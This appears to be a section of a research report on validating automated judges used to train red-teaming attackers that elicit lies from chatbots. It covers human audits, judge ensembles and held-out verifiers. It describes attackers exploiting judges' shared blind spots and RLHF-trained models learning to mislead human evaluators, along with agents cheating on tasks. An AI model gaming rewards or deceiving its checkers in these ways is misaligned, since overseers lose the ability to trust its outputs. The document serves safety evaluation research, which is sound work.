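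Fixing the most exposed blind spot would not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a model had exploited first, exploitation moved to another pattern and began only 10 or 20 steps later. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that researchers had retrained on the strings that fooled them. A new search still found strings that these judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The developer would have to repeat the ranking after each repair, and would still need checks during training, when the attacker's prompts no longer resemble those in the original sample.

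## Human audits of what the judge flagged

The most direct check during training is a human audit, in which people label a sample of the flagged replies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported an attack success rate but only 13 used human annotation.

Even a quick look at the flagged replies can reveal scoring errors. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful attacks. When the researchers read the replies, they found that most were refusals that the scorer had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase.

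Lies take longer to check than harmful content, because a reply alone rarely shows what the target model believed. Nobody appears to have published an audit of the replies that a trained attacker elicited and a judge flagged as lies, so the best evidence comes from judges of harmful content.

### A judge's flags, checked by hand

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal, reports an audit of more than 6,600 replies. Its judges checked for harmful content, not lies. The researchers used five attack methods to put 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to four open-weight models. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the replies, and people labelled only those it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies, and paid labellers, who first had to pass a ten-example quiz, labelled the other 4,272.

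The labellers rated each reply from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They assessed whether the target had gone along with the request, not whether its instructions would work. This standard favours the judge, because flagging a reply with faulty instructions still counts as correct.

The attacks differ in how they use a judge's score. The researchers class three of them as not using it, although they describe one of these as refining its prompts with a judge's feedback. Another, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and picks the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. The remaining attack uses the score during optimisation to decide how to change the prompt. It is the closest to a trained attacker, though it adjusts the prompt's text rather than a model's weights.

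The researchers then gave 2,746 labelled replies to four other judges. Half of the replies were harmful according to the human labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the judges were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time. Accuracy also depended on the target model. When the researchers sent undisguised harmful requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

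A judge can rank replies well and still have low accuracy if its cut-off is in the wrong place. The researchers therefore calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. The lowest value came from the attack that used a judge's score in its optimisation. Moving the cut-off would not have helped much, because the rankings were so poor.

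The audit shows that once one judge has flagged a reply, another may be of little help in deciding whether the flag is correct. It doesn't show that judges do no better than chance on ordinary replies, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in the test, which removed most of the plain refusals that judges usually get right. In a comparison by Wan and colleagues that included refusals, eight automatic evaluators all gave the same verdict on 928 of 1,040 replies.

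The audit gives less support to the idea that attacks exploit the judge more as they proceed. Humans rated the flagged replies about as harmful late in the optimisation as early on. Those ratings should have fallen if the attacks had increasingly exploited the judge's errors. But this may not apply to trained attackers, which carry what they learn from one prompt to the next, because the audited attacks search for one prompt at a time.

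The preprint of *A Coin Flip for Safety* contradicts itself on some basic numbers. It gives the number of labelled replies as both 6,642 and 6,442. The larger figure is probably right, because it is the sum of the two batches and the ICML conference's listing of the paper repeats it. The preprint also counts 1,437 replies as harmful and calls this 78% of the total, when it is 22%. The researchers say elsewhere that the number of replies falls with each step up the five-point scale. In that case the top three levels can't contain more than 60% of the replies, so 22% is the more likely figure. Only about one in five of StrongREJECT's flags would then have been correct, but this needs checking against the full conference paper or the released labels before anyone relies on it.

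### Judges that agreed and were wrong

Four judges had scored the same replies, so the researchers could test whether agreement between them was a sign of accuracy. They measured agreement with a score that is 1 when all the judges give the same verdict and 0 when they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average agreement score was close to 1 even though the judges consistently disagreed with the human labels. The average of the judges' own scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

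The researchers also checked each judge's verdicts on the replies that the other three had all misjudged. For three of the judges, accuracy fell from 51% overall to 23% on these replies, from 54% to 17%, and from 59% to 30%. Accuracy would have stayed about the same if the judges had made their mistakes independently, so they shared many of them. Adding one of these judges to the others would mostly have repeated the same errors.

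One remedy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is to restrict tests to requests that judges handle well. Accuracy averaged 70% on the 41 requests that judges handled best. That result may be partly luck, because the researchers used the same accuracy figures to choose the requests. The remedy also doesn't suit an attacker that writes its own prompts, since training can lead the attacker back to the kinds of prompt the developer left out.

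### Correcting the success rate

Multiplying an attack success rate by the judge's precision gives a corrected rate. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N makes thousands of attempts at each request, which gives even a rare judge error many chances to occur, as the 25 attempts did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

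Human audits can reverse the ranking of two attacks, as in this invented example. Suppose the judge scores attack A as successful on 90% of requests and attack B on 50%. If people confirm 20% of the successes flagged for A and 60% of those flagged for B, the corrected rates are 18% for A and 30% for B.

The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If flags were independent and each had a 22% chance of being correct, a developer would need 13 to be 95% sure that at least one was correct. But flags on the same request aren't independent, so 13 flags on one ambiguous question may give little more assurance than a single flag.

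The correction also leaves out any real cases that the judge missed. The researchers did not label unflagged replies because most were obvious refusals that would have used up the labelling budget. Wan and colleagues' smaller study shows how much missed cases can matter. One of its researchers labelled all 1,040 replies to one attack, whether or not an evaluator had flagged them, and counted 48 (4.6%) as successes. The table gives results for four of the eight evaluators, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

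| Evaluator | Reported success rate | Flags confirmed | Rate corrected for precision | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.5% | 60% | 3.9% | 7 of 48 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.3% | 69% | 4.3% | 3 of 48 |
| HarmBench classifier | 3.2% | 82% | 2.6% | 21 of 48 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 22% | 1.3% | 35 of 48 |

For the HarmBench classifier, the correction moves the rate further from 4.6%, because it removes six wrong flags but doesn't add the 21 successes the classifier missed. OpenAI Moderation's reported rate looks fairly accurate only because its 45 wrong flags roughly offset its 35 misses.

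Many of those wrong flags were on refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. Beutel and colleagues had used OpenAI's Moderation API in the reward for their attacker, so some of the attacker's apparent successes may also have been refusals. However, the API may have changed between the two studies.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a fuller correction based on both of the judge's error rates. With t for the share of real cases that the judge catches and f for the share of other replies that it wrongly flags,

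share of real cases = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

To estimate t and f, people have to label some flagged and some unflagged replies to the attacker's current prompts. In the earlier invented example with β at 0.1, training raised the share of flagged replies to 37%. With the error rates for ordinary prompts (t = 90% and f = 5%), the formula would put the share of lies at 38%. The true share was about 5%, because the attacker had moved to prompts on which the judge often erred, and f had risen to about 35%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly advises researchers who compare models to justify any use of one set of error rates for several models.

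### Designing an audit for lies

Developers need a written rule for what counts as a lie before the audit starts. Wan and colleagues, who were labelling harmful content, wrote their rule after a trial round and finalized it before the main round. This lets the labeller find awkward cases early without changing the standard halfway through.

Developers should audit a random sample of all the flagged replies. If they read only the highest-scoring replies, or the ones that someone found striking, they can't infer how many of the others are real lies.

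Trained attackers produce many similar prompts, so most of a simple random sample may be of one kind. It helps to group similar flagged examples first and then sample at random within each group. Auditors can use an embedding model to form the initial groups, as Casper and colleagues did with GPT-3's sentences, and then merge or split the groups by hand.

Poorly chosen groups make an estimate less precise, but they don't bias it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, studied a related problem, in which people check some of a model's exam answers to estimate how many are correct. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, which was often misleading. The estimate was still unbiased, because this requires only random sampling within each group and weighting each group by its size.

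In an invented example, an attacker makes 25,000 attempts and the judge flags 10,000 replies as lies. Of the flagged replies, 9,000 answer ambiguous questions and 1,000 answer other prompts. Auditors check 100 replies from each group.

| | Flags | Checked | Confirmed | Estimated lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 9,000 | 100 | 5 | 450 |
| Other prompts | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 800 |
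| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 85 | 1,250 |

The judge's estimated precision is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%. Without the weights, the estimate would be too high, at 85 out of 200 (42.5%), because the other prompts supplied half of the sample but only a tenth of the flags. Correcting for precision lowers the attack success rate from 40%, as measured by the judge, to 5%.

To find the margin of error, one adds up a term for each group:

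variance = sum of w² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

Here w is the group's share of all flags, N is the number of flags in the group, n is the number checked, and p is the share confirmed. The result is about 0.0004, and its square root, the standard error, is about 2 percentage points. Going two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95% range of about 9% to 16%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the ambiguous questions, because they make up most of the flags.

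If the auditors instead divided their 200 checks in proportion to group size, with 180 ambiguous questions and 20 other prompts, the margin would shrink from about 4.0 to 3.4 points. The gain can be larger when there are many groups of very different sizes. In Choi and colleagues' simulations with 200 labels, proportional sampling reduced the typical error from 4.6 to 2.5 points. But proportional sampling can leave too few checks to assess a small group. If auditors confirmed 16 of 20 flags from other prompts, the share they would confirm across that whole group could be from about 58% to 92%. If they confirmed 80 of 100, the range would be 71% to 87%.

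The example also shows why developers shouldn't dismiss a whole group because most of its flags are wrong. The ambiguous questions contain an estimated 450 lies, more than a third of the total. That estimate is rough because it is based on 5 confirmed lies in a sample of 100. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, or about 200 to 1,000 lies.

If auditors check 30 flags from a group and confirm no lies, up to about 10% of the group could still be real lies. If the share were 10%, the chance of drawing 30 flags without a single lie would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3 divided by the number of flags checked, so auditors would have to check about 300 flags without finding a lie to lower the limit to 1%.

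The rule also applies to unflagged replies. The example has 15,000 of these, so if auditors checked 300 and found no lies, there could still be up to 150 missed lies in the full set. Mixing flagged and unflagged replies also keeps auditors from assuming that the judge found something wrong with each one.

### What auditors should see and record

For each reply, auditors need the full conversation, including the system prompt. They also need the target's answers to neutral versions of the question and reliable sources for any factual claims. They should see the target's reasoning if it was written out. Without this material, they have the same difficulty telling whether the target lied as a judge that reads only the reply.

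A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show which error a judge found. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tried to induce errors in a model's answers, then examined answers that avoided the induced claim but that a judge still flagged. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false positives and confirmed none as false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had caught a different error, two came from mistakes in the original labels, and one was unclear. By the rule of three, up to about 12% of such flags could still be false alarms.

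In an audit for lies, useful labels would include honest mistakes, fiction, ambiguous questions and text that makes no claim. Developers can use these labels to identify which weakness in the judge to fix.

Auditors should also be allowed to answer "can't tell." For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers independently labelled 240 replies as safe, harmful or ambiguous. After they settled their disagreements, 108 replies were still labelled ambiguous. They had chosen many of the replies because automatic judges disagreed on them, so a random sample would probably contain fewer ambiguous ones. But unclear cases may be more common when auditors judge whether the target lied, because its beliefs are harder to establish than whether it complied with a request.

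When auditors can't decide whether some answers are lies, developers can report the estimated precision as a range. Suppose the auditors in the example confirmed 5 of the 100 ambiguous questions but couldn't decide on another 10. The estimated precision would be 12.5% if none of the 10 were lies and 21.5% if all of them were, before allowing for sampling error.

### A fresh sample after each retraining

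The obvious next step after an audit finds false positives is to retrain the judge on them. The old sample is then no longer a fair test, because the judge has been trained on the right answers. The attacker's prompts will also change, just as exploitation moved to a new pattern when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first. Developers therefore need to audit a new random sample from a new run and regroup what they find, since the new prompts may not fit the old groups.

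Each new target chatbot also needs its own audit. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' accuracy varied between targets even when the attack was the same, so precision measured on one target may not hold for another.

### When the auditors are wrong

Human auditors also make mistakes, and these matter most when real lies are rare. Suppose none of the 9,000 flags on ambiguous questions is a lie, but auditors wrongly confirm 5% of the honest replies they read. They would still confirm about 5 out of 100, as in the example. The 450 estimated lies would not exist, and the judge's precision would be about 8% instead of 12.5%.

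An error rate of 5% is not especially pessimistic, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 of the paid labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Truth may be harder to label than harm, because the two contractors who labelled each sentence in CommonClaim agreed only 60.5% of the time.

A second auditor could recheck every confirmed case. If each auditor wrongly confirmed an honest reply 5% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly confirm the same one 0.25% of the time. But the second auditor will probably repeat the first's mistake on a reply that would mislead most readers.

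Auditors also can't check what they know nothing about. Wan and colleagues found that someone with programming experience could judge whether a piece of code would work, but might accept a fabricated claim about the history or geography of an unfamiliar country. In an audit for lies, such a person could mistake a lie for an honest answer. The study's labels came from one person, so it can't show how often another labeller would have disagreed.

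Training can make wrong answers harder for people to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for output that people are likely to approve of. In one task, Llama-2-7B read long passages, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote programs. The reward came from an automatic stand-in for human approval.

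Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The students had ten minutes to test a program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training | Wrong output accepted before | Wrong output accepted after |
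|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but after training they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests the students wrote. Wen and colleagues warned that developers who spot-check a few examples could be misled in the same way.

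These models had learned to win approval. The target in a search for lies stays fixed, so it isn't trained to persuade the auditors, but the attacker learns from the judge's verdicts. If developers keep correcting the judge with human labels, they will remove the errors that people can see. The judge's remaining false positives will increasingly be replies that people also mistake for lies, so an audit would wrongly confirm them as lies.

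Later work has cast doubt on how Wen and colleagues obtained their result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that, in roughly 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. The chatbot could therefore still learn to sound right, but it had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

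Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward. They gave both models enough of the passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they took that context away again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study.

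Wen's team defended the design in a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique. They said cutting text short is common in popular training software, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated people who don't have time to check a long article.

This dispute is mainly about whether ordinary training would teach a model to mislead people, but the readers' verdicts are still informative about audits. Even before the reinforcement learning, the readers were wrong on more than 40% of two-choice questions, when guessing would have been wrong on 50%. Three minutes was evidently too little time to check an answer against a long passage. Auditors who have to assess possible lies that quickly could be about as unreliable as the judge they are checking.

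## Judge ensembles: what agreement between judges protects against

An audit finds a judge's mistakes only after the attacker has earned a reward for them. A judge ensemble is meant to withhold that reward during training, by having several judges score each reply and combining their verdicts. This can work when only one judge makes a given mistake, but if all the judges make it, the attacker still gets its reward.

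### Five ways to combine judges

The simplest rule is to average the judges' scores. A majority vote rewards a reply only if more than half of the judges flag it, and unanimity requires all of them to. When judges give graded scores, the closest equivalent to unanimity is to use the lowest score, so that the most sceptical judge decides. The fifth rule lowers the reward when the judges disagree:

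reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

The earlier invented example, extended to three judges, shows how these rules differ. On ordinary prompts, the target lies in 10% of its replies, and each judge catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. On a second kind of prompt, the target never lies, but one judge flags 60% of its replies while the other two flag only the usual 5%. On a third kind, all three judges flag every honest reply. The table gives the average reward for each kind of prompt, assuming that the judges' errors are otherwise independent.

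| Rule | Ordinary prompts | One judge's blind spot | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 0.135 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Average of three | 0.135 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Average minus variance (λ = 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Unanimity or lowest score | 0.07 | 0.002 | 1 |

Averaging the judges' scores reduces the reward for exploiting one judge's blind spot, but that reward is still higher than the reward for ordinary prompts. Beutel and colleagues' attacker had this type of reward, and it mostly raised the easier of the two scores. The variance penalty at λ = 1 makes the reward for the blind spot slightly lower than the reward for ordinary prompts, but at λ = 0.5 it would still be higher. Majority and unanimity rules remove most of the incentive to exploit a single judge.

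No rule for combining the judges' verdicts lowers the reward for prompts that exploit a blind spot all the judges share. Requiring unanimity slightly increases the advantage of these prompts over ordinary ones, which now earn less. With the KL penalty at β = 0.1, the odds of a prompt that exploits the shared blind spot would end up almost twice as high under unanimity as under a single judge.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

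If three judges each wrongly flag 5% of honest replies, and their errors are independent, all three will flag 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of honest replies. If 2% of honest replies are instead of a kind that all three misread, each judge's overall error rate can still be 5%, but all three will flag at least 2% of honest replies, which is 160 times the rate with independent errors.

The next table also assumes, as in the first section, that 2% of all replies are lies.

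| Rule | Honest replies flagged, independent errors | Honest replies flagged, 2% shared | Lies caught | Precision, independent errors | Precision, 2% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 5% | 90% | 27% | 27% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 2.3% | 97% | 73% | 47% |
| Unanimity of three | 0.01% | 2.0% | 73% | 99% | 43% |

Requiring a unanimous vote misses many lies, since three independent judges that each catch 90% of lies all flag only 73% of them. If the judges' errors are independent, the flags that remain are almost all correct. If the judges share errors, unanimity does slightly worse than a majority vote on both precision and missed lies, because it discards real lies that the majority would catch but keeps nearly all of the majority's wrong flags.

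These figures are for an untrained attacker. An attacker that learned to elicit only the kind of reply the judges misread would earn a reward every time, and precision would be zero under every rule.

Real judges share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

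effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges at 0.21 are worth about 3.5. Adding more helps very little, since the formula never rises above 1/ρ, which here is about 4.8. Hossain and colleagues also found that errors shared by most judges and errors confined to a smaller group favour different voting rules, so they advise choosing the rule on trusted examples before applying it to new data.

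The judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this by treating each score as the true value plus that judge's error. If the true value were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. Three scores of 0.9 could therefore come from a lie that the judges recognised or an honest reply that they all misread.

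Afrin and Shihab also limit how far the winning score can overstate true quality when someone picks the best of K replies to one prompt. Apart from any error common to all replies to that prompt, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v log K)

where v measures the spread of the error in the judges' average score. If we apply this to ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, the limit is about 54% of the limit for one judge, compared with 32% if their errors were independent. This is less reassuring for red teaming. An error common to every reply to a prompt can't affect the choice between those replies, but an attacker chooses the prompt, so it can look for prompts on which that error is large.

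### Ensembles of reward models

The early experiments used reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer. Developers use these predictions as rewards when they train chatbots. Too much of this training can cause over-optimization, where the predicted score keeps rising while the chatbot's answers get worse.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human raters. It labelled the training comparisons, and its scores were treated as the true quality. In some runs the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

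The first test was to pick the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each question. Quality did not decline when the ensemble used the lowest score from its models or penalized variance between their scores, but it did decline with plain averaging when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

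Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the model was trained on the average score, but only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. This suggests that averaging had let the model exploit individual reward models.

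Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model would share its errors. To compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not, they pretrained five copies of a language model, T5, from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. They measured quality with a larger T5 model trained on the same data, and with PaLM 2, which had not seen that data.

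In one test, the reward models picked the best of several summaries of Reddit posts. The larger T5 preferred the chosen summary to one from the original model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, over-optimization was most common with single reward models. In the larger T5's evaluations, it affected separately pretrained ensembles only when their members were of the smallest size. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more over-optimization, so the larger T5, which was trained on the same data as the reward models, had probably missed some of their errors.

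Some exploits worked on every member of the ensemble. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers were in list form, but after training with the ensemble, the assistant used lists in about half of its answers. A summarization model's summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. Another model, trained for factual consistency, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move a model so far from the original data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They would then agree confidently, so a penalty for disagreement would have no effect.

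The two sets of results are compatible. Coste and colleagues' noise was random, so it contained no consistent pattern for all five reward models to learn, whereas real human preferences do contain such patterns. If their 7-billion-parameter model shared a bias with the small ones, exploiting that bias would have looked like an improvement.

### Training against a panel of language models

No published experiment appears to have trained an attacker against a panel of lie-detecting judges. Two recent experiments trained a different kind of model against panels that scored its answers.

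In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using language models to score the quality of its answers. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the model scored 0.338 when trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge, 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 0.307 with the average of the two judges' scores. Training with the better judge alone therefore worked better than averaging the two.

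The researchers then stopped answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed from affecting training, by replacing each one's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same question. This removed only about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347. The best score, 0.364, came from a different pair of judges, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, with a second change that gave more weight to the more certain judge.

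But the gain was fragile. Without the certainty weights, that second pair scored 0.295, worse than either judge alone, even when the researchers dropped the disagreements. On the scientific questions, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also warn that biases shared by the judges remain, and that dropping disagreements could discard a case in which one judge correctly spots a problem the others miss. In a search for lies, that judge might be the only one with evidence of what the target believes.

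The second experiment tested a shared error directly. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer was meant to earn 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, and a judge decided which answers were correct. The researchers made each judge strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The judges then rejected most of the correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire.

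The models learned to stop answering such questions, including ones they had not seen in training. After training with one of four single judges, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 89% to 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen2.5-7B refused 53% to 82%. Training with a majority vote of five judges did not help. Llama refused 95%, and Qwen refused 85%, which was more than it refused with any of the four single judges. The judges came from different developers, but when one of four rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually did too.

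This experiment resembles lie detection because a judge that rejects a correct answer treats a true statement as false. If an attacker were rewarded for eliciting false statements, the same panel would reward it for asking for the capital of the Roman Empire, even if the target correctly answered "Rome". The main caveat is that the panel was unusually strict. At their default settings, the single judges rejected at most two of the twelve correct former-state answers in the training questions.

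Yue and Vance also found that errors on single answers were mostly confined to the questions where the model had encountered them, while errors about a whole kind of question spread to new ones. Ensembles are better at removing isolated errors, so they help less against the errors that spread. An attacker could still exploit an isolated error by repeating one prompt. A reward for variety would discourage that, but it would not discourage asking many different questions about former states.

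### What makes judges usefully different

Using judges from several developers is the easiest way to get variety, and it helps to some extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models share a developer or base architecture, but also when the models are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that the most accurate judges shared more errors, even across developers. Picking the best model from each company may therefore produce a panel with less variety than one would expect.

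Even adding a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and using the two types in sequence brought only small gains.

An ensemble can also combine judges trained on different labels. In the GPT-3 experiment, averaging five classifiers trained on the same labels did not remove the rewards for the printed obscenities and code. Requiring the judge trained on human labels to agree with the others would have removed those rewards. But ChatGPT and the contractors agreed so rarely about what was false that such an ensemble would probably have missed most of the statements that people considered false.

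Giving judges different evidence seems more promising. When Yue and Vance showed a judge the correct answer, it could separate right answers from wrong ones without being as strict, and the models trained with it kept answering questions about former states. *AgentTune* (2026), a training system for models that use tools, adds a fixed rule that caps its language-model judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the documents it is supposed to rely on.

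To detect lies, a developer could combine a belief check with a fact database and flag a reply only when both checks do. The belief check would clear most honest mistakes. The database would clear the chatbot that gave two answers about whether a company made money, once it was established which figure each answer referred to.

Requiring the two checks to agree would not remove the vampire story, which contradicts the database and, presumably, the target's neutral answers. The checks use different evidence, but neither tests whether the target meant the claim sincerely. Probes of the target's internal activations might help, although those von Klinski and colleagues tested had their own blind spot for disobedience. Choosing each new judge to address a known error of the existing panel is probably more useful than choosing one that is different in general.

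### Costs

Three judges normally require three times as many calls as one, but under unanimity a developer can run them in sequence and stop as soon as one clears the reply. With the ordinary prompts in the first table, 25,000 attempts would take about 30,000 calls instead of 75,000. This saves fewer calls as the attacker improves, because more replies go through all three judges.

Some methods approximate an ensemble with less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several scoring layers to one shared model and uses the lowest score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has one judge score a random selection of the criteria each time, which imitates an ensemble without extra calls to the judge. These methods may make it harder to exploit one scoring layer or one criterion, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they won't remove errors that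 come from the underlying model.

The other drawback is that strict rules miss some lies. *Debate as Reward* (2026), which trained a model to propose research ideas, argues that rewarding a bad idea does more harm than failing to reward a good one, because training then reinforces the bad idea. The same argument supports using a strict panel to train an attacker, up to a point. If the panel misses 27% of lies at random, the attacker still gets some reward for every kind of lie. But if one judge always misses a certain kind, requiring unanimity removes all reward for it, and the attacker has no reason to look for it.

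### Using disagreement to choose what people read

Disagreement between judges is an easy way to find difficult cases for human auditors. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, used two judges that agreed on 93.6% of the runs. Its 31 human labels were concentrated on hard cases, especially those where the judges disagreed. The judges had agreed on 23 of the labelled cases, and the human label matched theirs in 18. The other five show that judges can agree and still be wrong. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens in general, because the labelled sample favoured difficult cases.

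Evidence is mixed on whether choosing examples to label by disagreement works better than choosing them at random. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which labelling the examples that divided an ensemble of reward models worked no better than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model.

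In the example with a 2% shared error, the three judges would disagree on about 91 of 1,000 replies, and 5 of those would be lies. All three would flag another 34, of which 15 would be lies and about 20 would be honest. Auditors who read only the disagreements would find the 5 lies rejected for lack of a unanimous flag, but they would miss the roughly 20 honest replies that all three judges flagged, which make up more than half of the replies that earn a reward.

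Auditors therefore also need to check a random sample of the unanimous flags, and they should spend a larger share of their time on it as training continues. An attacker will produce fewer disagreements between judges if it finds a blind spot they share, but also if it gets better at eliciting obvious lies.

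## Held-out verification: checking an attacker's finds with a test it was not trained on

Every judge in an ensemble helps set the reward, so training can still lead the attacker to mistakes they all make. A held-out verifier is a check that developers keep out of the reward and out of every decision about training. They run it on a sample of the attacker's finds and compare its verdicts with the training judge's. The verifier can be another model, a fixed rule, a record of what the target did, or people labelling a random sample. Because the attacker wasn't trained to fool it, the verifier is useful even if it is no more accurate than the judge on ordinary replies.

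### A gap that widens during training

In the first section's invented example, the attacker could write ordinary prompts, which sometimes drew out lies, or misleading prompts, on which the judge flagged 60% of honest replies. Suppose a held-out verifier catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest replies on both kinds of prompt. As before, a smaller β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model.

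| | Judge flags | Verifier flags | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 11% | 3 points |
| β = 0.2 | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| β = 0.1 | 37% | 7% | 31 points |
| β = 0.05 | 60% | 3% | 57 points |

The judge's figures look like progress. The verifier's figures fall, because the target is lying less often.

*Rubric Dropout* graded the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family. The warning sign is a growing gap between the two sets of scores. The paper ignored the size of the gap, since a judge that is always too generous by the same amount only shifts its score curve up.

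*SeekJudge* (2026) gives an example of this from agents that operate desktop software. When an agent was trained with a reward model called CUAJudge, its pass rate rose by 30.1 points over 75 training steps according to CUAJudge, but by only 5.1 points according to a rule-based check. With another reward model, OS-Themis, the pass rate began about 17 points below the rule-based rate and ended about 14 below. This gap was large, but it changed by only about 3 points, so there was little sign that the agent had learned to exploit OS-Themis.

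The gap between the answers a checker accepts and the answers that are correct can grow quickly. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 20 rounds of training on a total of 320 answers raised the share that a faulty checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Before training began, 56% of the accepted answers were already wrong, so the experiment shows how fast an exploit can spread but doesn't show how a model discovers one.

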